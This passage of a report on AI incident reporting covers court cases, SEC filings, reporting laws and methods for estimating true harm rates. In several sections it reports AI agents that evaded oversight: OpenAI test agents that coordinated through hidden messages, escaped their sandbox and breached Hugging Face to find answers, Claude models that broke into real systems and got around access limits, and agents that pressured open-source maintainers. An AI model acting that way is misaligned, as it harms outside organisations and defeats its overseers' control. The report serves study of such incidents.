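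Settlements limit what lawsuits add to the public record. In January 2026, Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, agreed to settle lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had harmed their children. The complaints remain public, but no jury will decide whether the chatbots caused the alleged harm. A settlement is not an admission that they did, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

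### What court papers add

A plaintiff's lawyers write a complaint to persuade, and they choose which messages to quote from a long chat history. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' allegations that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built in "industry-leading age-specific protections." An evaluation team can test whether a model goes along with a user's delusions in a long conversation without first deciding who is right, but it should not record the allegation as a confirmed harm.

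If the case continues, better evidence can emerge during discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Internal emails or test results may show what a company knew about a failure and when, which news stories can rarely establish. However, much of this material stays confidential, and a case that settles early may never produce it.

A court's findings can also be detailed enough to suggest a test. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made fake citations widely known, two New York lawyers filed a brief containing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also made up, according to Charlotin. A test that asks only for citations would miss the second failure, so a better one would also ask the model for the full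 text of a case it had just invented.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock markets must describe, in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. False or incomplete filings can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*). Filings might therefore reveal harms that the press missed.

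Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well filings cover harms that are already on record. They merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in them. They used language models to sort the incidents and the filings' warnings about AI into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, they checked whether those filings mentioned the incident's type of risk.

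| When the company's filings mentioned the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The filings missed 33% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but 98% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned the first type of risk in its filings but not the second. A team that used filings to set its priorities would test heavily for failures that cost companies money but would hardly test for damage to the press.

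A match does not mean that the company reported the incident, since companies reported only 33 of the 1,901. The warning may also be too general to be useful. In a sample of 94 matched incidents, the filing described the right kind of harm in 89, but almost half of those descriptions were general statements about the company's AI. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a match for a Bing chatbot that made things up. A company with no matching warning did not necessarily break the law or hide anything, since it may have judged the risk too small to matter to investors.

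The result also depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share missed falls from 50% to 42%. If any mention of any AI harm counts, it falls to 26%.

The share of incidents missed also fell, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies do not seem to have learned from their own incidents. Companies began disclosing a new type of AI risk 972 times, and only 6% of these disclosures came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Most of the 972 came after ChatGPT's release, when many companies added AI warnings at about the same time.

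The 1,901 matched incidents are themselves a skewed selection from the three databases. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because many reports of scams and deepfakes don't name a company. The study also had to leave out private companies, including OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any company that files with the SEC except Alphabet.

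## What voluntary and mandatory reports leave out

Someone who sees an AI system cause harm can report it without waiting for a journalist or a lawyer. Users post screenshots, researchers write to companies, and a few laws require AI developers to report the worst events to the authorities. These reports can reveal harms that the press and the courts miss, but they leave out most of what happens because people have good reasons not to report and the laws set high thresholds for what must be reported.

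### Who reports and who keeps quiet

Users often see a failure first and can post a screenshot in a minute, but they are probably more likely to share something shocking or funny than something embarrassing. A programmer whose AI agent deletes a folder may post about it to warn others, while someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice about a rash may tell nobody. Security researchers look for weaknesses and earn credit for finding them, so their reports contain many demonstrated weaknesses but little realized harm, meaning harm that a real party suffered.

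Deployers, the businesses that build AI systems into their own services, see failures that outsiders never hear about. But a bank that reports a faulty chatbot admits a mistake to its customers, and its contract with the developer may require it to keep the details confidential. Developers can often search records from many users at once, but they also have a lot to lose by reporting failures. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report may set out what engineers knew and when, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher.

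Even a company willing to report incidents cannot report those it has not noticed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It finds that few systems are meant both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them. Staff are unlikely to voluntarily report a mistake to an agency that might fine them.

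### What other industries miss

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports of errors and close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics since 1976. NASA removes the reporters' names, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a strong reason to file, particularly if radar recorded the mistake, but less reason if nobody could trace it. NASA warns that the reports cannot show how common a problem is.

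Reporting of drug side effects is much less complete. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. In the studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was still 85%.

Hospital staff report even less. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) looked for patient harm in 795 records from three hospitals and found 393 adverse events by all methods combined. Reviewers who read the charts found 354 of these, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems picked up four.

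Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. The rate is probably high partly because a bird strike often leaves visible evidence and usually isn't anyone's fault. The FAA also receives reports from several groups. Most come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports.

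The share of events reported in these examples runs from 1% to 91%, so they are no better than malpractice claims as a basis for estimating the total number of AI incidents from the number reported. The share can also change quickly within one industry. In 2007 the maker of a thyroid drug sold in New Zealand changed the inactive ingredients in its tablets but kept the active ingredient the same. *Thyroxine* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes how reports of side effects went from 14 in about 30 years to more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change, as newspapers and television covered patients' complaints. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but publicity almost certainly accounts for much of the increase.

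### Scheming incidents posted on X

AI has no equivalent of a hospital chart review that covers every company's systems, but users post a lot of evidence in public. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers did not intend. They collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, expressed alarm or described suspicious behaviour, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

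A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420. A stronger model then read the posts and screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot more plausibly explained by scheming or related behaviour than by an ordinary error. The model scored 895 posts at 5 or higher. Shaffer Shane and colleagues then merged reports of the same event and removed experiments, leaving 698 incidents.

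The 698 incidents include behaviour that is only related to scheming, such as openly disobeying an instruction. About three-quarters of them scored 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring case, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

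Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that people can fake screenshots, exaggerate what happened or mistake an error for scheming. They told the model to mark down doubtful posts, but they did not contact every poster. Their method for merging duplicates could also have combined separate events or counted the same event twice. On a test set of 52 posts, the model agreed with the two human reviewers' joint scores slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. This agreement supports the scoring but cannot show that the screenshots are genuine.

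Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. But neither comparison accounts for how much people used coding agents. If several times as many people were using them by March, incidents could have multiplied without any agent becoming more likely to misbehave. Users may also have become better at spotting this behaviour and posting the evidence.

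The study is more useful for finding scenarios. It found behaviour that researchers had previously seen only in experiments, and cases that the AIID had missed. However, X attracts many people who build software with AI and worry about its safety, and a nurse or a benefits officer whose AI system deceives them is less likely to post a transcript there. A team that based its tests on these posts would probably write too many about coding.

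### What developers must report by law

A legal duty should reduce the effect of individual motives, but only for events that the law covers.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) and of high-risk systems (Article 73) | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models |
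| Harm that triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk | Same as California |
| Events without harm | None | Deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Same as California |
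| Deadline | Article 55: without undue delay. Article 73: 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |

Most of the definitions and deadlines in the table come from Sidhu and colleagues. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives New York's 72-hour limit. It also notes that both state laws place duties only on model developers, so a hospital or bank that uses a model does not have to report incidents under either law.

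California counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice would fall far below that threshold. A hiring system that discriminates could count as a serious incident in the EU but not in California. California's main provision for events that have not hurt anyone is its clause on deception, which exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it. New York's legislators originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later adopted California's definition.

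Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026. The RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Article 73 depends on the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. In 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those rules to as late as December 2027.

The California Legislature exempted the individual reports from public records requests, so outsiders will learn little from them. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts reports from the public (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), has to summarize incidents for the legislature and the governor. It cannot include anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so an evaluation team that wants to turn an incident into a test will probably not find enough detail in the summary.

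### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The models were supposed to have no internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that agents that could not solve their tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. They exploited security flaws to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack.

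The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led investigators to the agents, and the next day they connected the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

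OpenAI could have found out much earlier. One of its teams had noticed agents using the message board and getting online in late May. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not understand why that activity mattered, so they fixed the immediate problem and let testing resume.

This was one of the most serious AI incidents anyone had disclosed, but California did not require a report. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Nobody had died or been physically injured. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

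Yet OpenAI's voluntary account contains detail that evaluators need. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Evaluators could use this to design a test in which the assigned task is impossible and the only apparent way to succeed is to break the rules.

OpenAI also chose what outsiders could investigate. It asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only up to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the groups agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Evaluators can therefore learn more from this work about the models' failures than about OpenAI's.

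### How many other incidents there were

The figure of tens of thousands of incidents that Axios reported on 26 September came from unnamed sources. They described the incidents broadly, as cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, these included both failed and successful attempts to get around safeguards. Some came from tests in which researchers were trying to make the models misbehave. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

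Large-scale testing can easily produce a number like this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not solve without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Mills reports that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The count is evidence that models misbehave under pressure fairly often, but it is not comparable to the AIID's count of alleged harms and near harms.

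Anthropic has published a much clearer count of its serious incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, it searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a test) and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

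These four incidents affected real organisations. In one, Claude mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, it uploaded malicious software to a public code repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a rate for ordinary use, because the search included many kinds of tests and training runs, and all four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests where an outside partner had left the internet connected by mistake.

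Anthropic's search also could not cover everything others had done with its models. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project.

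Counted by disclosure date, these incidents surge in the summer of 2026. Some of the increase may be real, since models were becoming more capable. But at least one incident had happened in January, and companies searched their records much harder after July than before, so the attention itself produced reports, as it did with the thyroid tablets.

### Anthropic's October disclosure and the federal response

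On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added four kinds of less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, and gave less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

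The affected government agencies supplied some of the missing details. The State Department told Curi, Caputo and Fried that a model had submitted 20 applications for American visas (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and looked for the real one when the practice form failed to load. Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

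| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 10–12 July | 19–20 July | Credentials and some private data taken |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Unauthorized access to outside systems |
| False homicide tip | July | Late September | Police received false information |
| 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | None processed |

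The delay ranged from about a week to about seven months. It was shortest for the only one of the four events that the victim had detected and made public first. A 15-day legal deadline does little to shorten the delay for incidents like the other three if it is counted from when the developer discovers them.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded to Anthropic's disclosure the same day by declaring that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and that doing so was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the task force named no penalty for companies that fail to do so. It later put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process.

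Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance in October, which Hoefer describes. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's limits or oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions were the primary cause. The definition therefore singles out no-adversary failures (harmful acts by an AI system that no attacker provoked), which news-based databases often mix with deliberate misuse. The agencies also include near misses and ask companies to preserve evidence and reconstruct what the agent did. Developers that followed the guidance would produce reports that evaluators could readily turn into tests, but they are not required to follow it.

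### Whether to require more reports

GovAI argues that developers should have to report near misses and incidents that occur during training, testing and internal use. The events of 2026 support this, since most of the incidents above happened in tests. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data companies must keep, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. This protection resembles the FAA's waiver and would address the fear of liability, which a legal duty to report could make worse on its own.

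Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want to extend reporting to the whole chain of businesses that deploy AI. New York defines frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them, but a small model can do serious damage if someone gives it access to a company's accounts. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download also cannot see what happens to it afterwards. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports less burdensome to file.

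Wider reporting duties could leave officials with too many uninformative reports. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes the related objection that the quarterly risk summaries SB 53 already requires from large developers could become a box-ticking exercise. The first scan in Anthropic's search, which looked for web addresses, flagged 2.3 million transcripts for every serious incident. Nobody proposes a reporting duty that broad, but a loosely worded duty to report near misses could still produce thousands of reports for each one worth reading.

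The objection is weaker if developers do not have to describe every near miss separately. They could file full reports on serious incidents and new kinds of near miss, and give only totals for the rest, along with the number of runs in which each behaviour could have occurred. Anthropic's 1.5% figure for escape attempts is more useful for setting weights than Axios's figure of tens of thousands, because it is a rate from a known type of test. Officials would still need a way to check the totals, since a company that searched its records less thoroughly would appear to have safer models.

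## Estimating true frequency from incomplete records

Developers publish few of the totals that would let outsiders calculate harm rates directly, so an evaluation team usually has to estimate how common a harm is from incomplete records, supplemented by usage figures, surveys or a second list of incidents. Sometimes the estimate is good enough to set weights, but sometimes its range is so wide that the team would do better to say it doesn't know.

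### Defining what to count

Mengesha and colleagues start by writing a question with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (the situation that exposes the subject to the harm), the risk event (what the analyst counts), and the timeframe (the period the count covers). Two of their questions are broken down below.

| Part | Chatbots and self-harm | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
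| Subject | Conversations between American users and chatbots | Autonomous vehicles |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Each million miles on American public roads |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them | A crash that injures someone or damages property |
| Timeframe | A calendar year | A calendar year |

The choice of risk event can change the estimate by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calculates expected loss by multiplying the chance that a system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of that harm. The self-harm question is about failures, and most bad responses probably injure nobody, whereas the car question is about crashes, where the damage has already happened. Ranking the two harms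 by these totals would therefore compare failures with actual damage.

A question can also be too narrow. If analysts ask only about teenagers who died by suicide after using a chatbot, they will find few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat finding far more partial matches than full ones as a sign that the question may need widening.

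### Grading the evidence

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately and grades the evidence for each.

| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | A regulator or company publishes the number |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Usage figures, surveys or complaints each cover part of the question |
| 3 | Ask specialists for a plausible range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
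| 4 | Abstain | The specialists cannot agree, or the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The overall confidence in a result is the weaker of its two grades. For self-driving cars, the harm estimate is in tier 1 because companies must report certain crashes to the American road safety regulator, which recorded 537 matching crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Exposure is in tier 2 because nobody publishes an exact count of the miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues used industry reports and Waymo's announcements to estimate 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. This drop is much better evidence of improving safety than the cars' shrinking share of incidents in the AIID.

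Mengesha and colleagues abstained from estimating how often facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests. Fewer than ten cases were documented each year. The best search count they found covered about 60,000 searches by federal agencies over several years, but state and local police run most searches. The true number of wrongful arrests could plausibly lie almost anywhere between those figures. Abstaining is a judgment about the evidence, and the rule exists to prevent teams from assuming that a poorly documented harm is rare.

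### The self-harm estimate step by step

The estimate of conversations about self-harm starts with the number of people using chatbots. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, with roughly 18% of them in the United States. To include other chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues divided the number of American ChatGPT users by ChatGPT's share of web traffic. For January 2024, 140 million × 18% ÷ 75% gives about 34 million American chatbot users a week. The estimate for December 2025 is 243 million.

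OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every week gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI published the share only once, in October 2025, so the estimate triples only because the number of users did. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots over those two years, the true increase was larger.

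Finally, Mengesha and colleagues assumed what share of these conversations went badly in each period, based on OpenAI's tests of successive models. The table splits the 2025 conversations by period on the assumption that user numbers grew steadily through the year.

| Period | Conversations at risk | Assumed share that went badly | Bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
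| January–July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| All of 2025 | 12 million | 33% (average) | 4 million |

The rate fell from 0.60 bad responses per conversation in 2024 to 0.33 in 2025, a ratio of about 0.56. The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is close to correct.

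The incident databases contribute almost nothing to these totals. The true number cannot be lower than the number of confirmed cases, but a minimum of a few cases hardly constrains an estimate in the millions. The software that Mengesha and colleagues built to search the databases does not report a trend if either year has fewer than three matches. By that rule, neither database can show a trend on its own, because for 2024 the AIID had only two matches and AIM had only one individual case after cleaning.

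### From two estimates to a classification

Mengesha and colleagues sort harms into four classes according to whether exposure and the harm rate are rising or falling.

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

Self-harm conversations come out as mitigating, though the name can mislead because the estimated number of bad responses still rose by 1.6 million.

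To allow for error, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half the estimate and double it. Mengesha and colleagues chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, then drew many random values from these ranges and classified each draw. Of the draws, 58.6% were mitigating, 31.6% were unclassifiable and 9.8% were escalating.

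With these inputs, the rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14%, and is too close to call in the rest, so the 58.6% is not the chance that the rate fell. The method then subtracts the smaller percentage from the larger, divides the remaining 68% or so between mitigating and escalating, and counts everything else as unclassifiable. This deliberately cautious step keeps a nearly even split from being presented as a finding.

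The uncertainty factors are rough guesses, and they don't fit this case well. Doubling the 2024 harm estimate gives 4.8 million bad responses, which is more than the 4 million conversations in which one could have occurred. The method also draws harm and exposure independently, even though Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure share. An error in the number of users would therefore affect both and leave the rate unchanged. The rate depends mostly on how much the failure share really fell.

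### OpenAI's tests and ordinary conversations

The failure shares are the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw bad responses, and it warns that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It also counts any response that doesn't fully comply with its guidelines as bad, which is broader than failing to discourage self-harm. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

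If chatbots fail in 6% of ordinary conversations rather than 60%, and the later shares are also ten times too high, the totals become 240,000 and 400,000. The rate still falls by the same proportion, because every share was overstated by the same factor.

But the exaggeration may not be constant. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A new model will tend to look better on these cases even if it is no better overall, because the test was built around the older models' weak spots rather than its own. OpenAI's other comparisons can be used to check the drops that Mengesha and colleagues assumed.

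| Change of model | Assumed drop in bad responses | Drop that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025 | 67% (from 60% to 20%) | More than 25%, for mental health emergencies in general |
| GPT-5 in August to GPT-5 in October | 60% (from 20% to 8%) | About 65% as the update rolled out; 44% to 61% on hard self-harm tests |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 in October | 87% (from 60% to 8%) | 52%, when experts rated answers in hard self-harm conversations |

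The August figure comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. The assumed drop between August and October is close to the one OpenAI reported, but the assumed drop from GPT-4o looks much too large. If GPT-4o failed 60% of the time, a 25% cut from that rate leaves 45% in August, and a 52% cut from the same rate leaves 29% in October. The 2025 total then becomes 5.5 million bad responses, and the rate falls only to 0.46.

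With that total and the same uncertainty factors, the classification is roughly 64% unclassifiable, 25% mitigating and 11% escalating. The rate probably still fell, since every comparison OpenAI published points to a fall. But the evidence for a large fall is weaker than the original classification suggests, and an evaluation team should not cut its self-harm tests because of that evidence.

### Dividing by the reporting probability

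If a team knows roughly what fraction of events are recorded, it can estimate the total number of events by dividing the number of records by that fraction. For example, if it finds 12 records of a harm and thinks that between 0.1% and 1% of events are recorded, it would estimate that between 1,200 (12 ÷ 0.01) and 12,000 (12 ÷ 0.001) events occurred.

Chance widens the range further. A process that produces 12 records on average could easily produce 7 or 18, and a standard 95% interval around 12 runs from about 6 to 21. The full range is therefore roughly 600 to 21,000 events, which is still less than a factor of 100, so the team might use it. If the reporting probability could be as low as 0.01%, the upper end would rise to 210,000 and the team should abstain.

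Dividing the number of records by the reporting probability gives an estimate of zero for a harm with no records, so such a harm needs an upper bound instead. If three records are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. At a reporting probability of 0.1%, an empty database is therefore compatible with as many as 3,000 events, which would produce three records on average.

The reporting probability is hard to find. For investment scams that use deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues used surveys of fraud victims, which suggested that about 4.8% complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency fraud it associates with AI-generated media. Multiplying these counts by about 20 gives roughly 850,000 and 1.24 million victims. However, the surveys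 date from 2005 to 2017 and covered consumer fraud in general, and nobody knows how many of the complaints involved deepfakes. Mengesha and colleagues left this harm unclassified.

Applying the same 4.8% to both years also adds no information about the trend. Complaints rose by about half, so the estimated number of victims did too. If victims had become more willing to complain, the calculation would have shown an increase in victims even if their true number had stayed the same.

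### Estimating the total from two overlapping lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many events are missing by comparing two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what fraction of a second catch is marked.

Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 60 incidents are on both. List A contains 60 of the 150 incidents on list B, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. The general formula is

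**estimated total = incidents on A × incidents on B ÷ incidents on both**

The two lists contain 290 different incidents between them, so about 210 are on neither.

The formula tends to overestimate the total when few incidents are on both lists. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, describes a correction by the statistician Chapman for small counts. It adds one to the size of each list and to the number of shared incidents, then subtracts one from the result. The correction lowers the total from 500 to 497 in this example, and from 150 to 111 for lists of 20 and 15 that share only 2 incidents.

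The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. The AIID and AIM violate this assumption, since they probably draw on many of the same newspapers. Incidents that the press covers heavily tend to appear in both databases, while those it ignores appear in neither. Suppose the true number of incidents is 500, but shared sources raise the overlap from 60 to 100. The estimate falls to 300, and the team wrongly concludes that its lists are nearly complete.

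Even when two databases share no sources, the formula underestimates the total if both are more likely to record prominent incidents than obscure ones. Suppose there are 100 prominent incidents and 900 obscure ones, and two independent databases each record 60% of the prominent incidents and 10% of the obscure ones. Each has 150 entries, and on average they share 36 prominent incidents and 9 obscure ones. The formula gives 150 × 150 ÷ 45 = 500, which is half the true total. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct totals of 100 and 900, but the estimate of 900 depends on only 9 shared incidents, and the analyst has to know in advance which incidents are hard to find.

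A wrong estimate can look precise. Theodoro tested a three-list version of the method on records of AI agents' actions, where the true total was known. When the lists lost records at random, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true total about 95% of the time. Theodoro then raised the losses by a fifth for actions that one of the lists could never include. The intervals were barely wider than before, but only 19% of them contained the true total.

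The analyst also has to decide which records describe the same event. Missed matches make the overlap between databases too small and the estimated total too large. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, they told a language model to keep records apart if the match was uncertain, because a missed match leaves a duplicate while a false match erases an incident. That rule was sensible for building a collection of incidents, but it would inflate a capture-recapture estimate.

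Capture-recapture works better when several sources collect information in different ways. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used a version that allows for differences in how easily sources pick up an incident. It estimated that existing records included 62% to 81% of deaths but 53% to 72% of fatal incidents, which suggests larger disasters were more likely to be recorded. Some dependence between the sources may remain after these adjustments.

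For AI harms, capture-recapture would work better with a news database and a set of hospital records than with two news databases. It still could not count events that no list could record, such as when a job applicant never learns that an AI system rejected the application.

### Setting bounds

When the team cannot defend a single estimate, it can calculate the range of frequencies that the missing cases allow. Srivastava and Sah credit this approach to Manski and suggest applying it to incident databases.

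Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft 1,000 discharge letters. Staff check 200 and find dangerous errors in 20. If we assume nothing about the other 800, the total number of letters with dangerous errors lies between 20 and 820. If staff picked the letters that looked most suspicious, the unchecked ones are probably no worse than the checked ones. If so, at most 10% of the unchecked letters contain dangerous errors, and the total lies between 20 and 100. This narrower range depends on that assumption, so staff should state the two together.

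Bounds can also help when the lists used in capture-recapture are not independent. In the first example, 140 incidents were only on list A, 90 were only on list B and 60 were on both. Under independence, the number on neither list is 140 × 90 ÷ 60 = 210. If being on one list multiplies the odds of being on the other by 5, that number is five times as large, or 1,050. A team that believes the true multiplier lies between 1 and 5 can therefore report a total of 500 to 1,340. When databases share sources, reporting this wide range is more honest than reporting only 500.

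The self-harm estimate supports a firmer conclusion when treated this way. If the number of conversations tripled and the failure share stayed at its 2024 level until the end of July 2025, there would already have been 3.2 million bad responses by then, compared with 2.4 million in all of 2024. Even if ChatGPT and its competitors had answered perfectly from August onwards, the 2025 total would have been a third higher than the 2024 total. If OpenAI's tests overstated every failure share tenfold, both totals would be smaller, but the increase would still be a third. The evidence that bad responses became more numerous is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much the rate fell.

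### When trends are more reliable than totals

A stable reporting bias cancels out of a trend, but a changing one does not, because the growth in records is the product of two other growth factors:

**growth in records = growth in events × growth in reporting probability**

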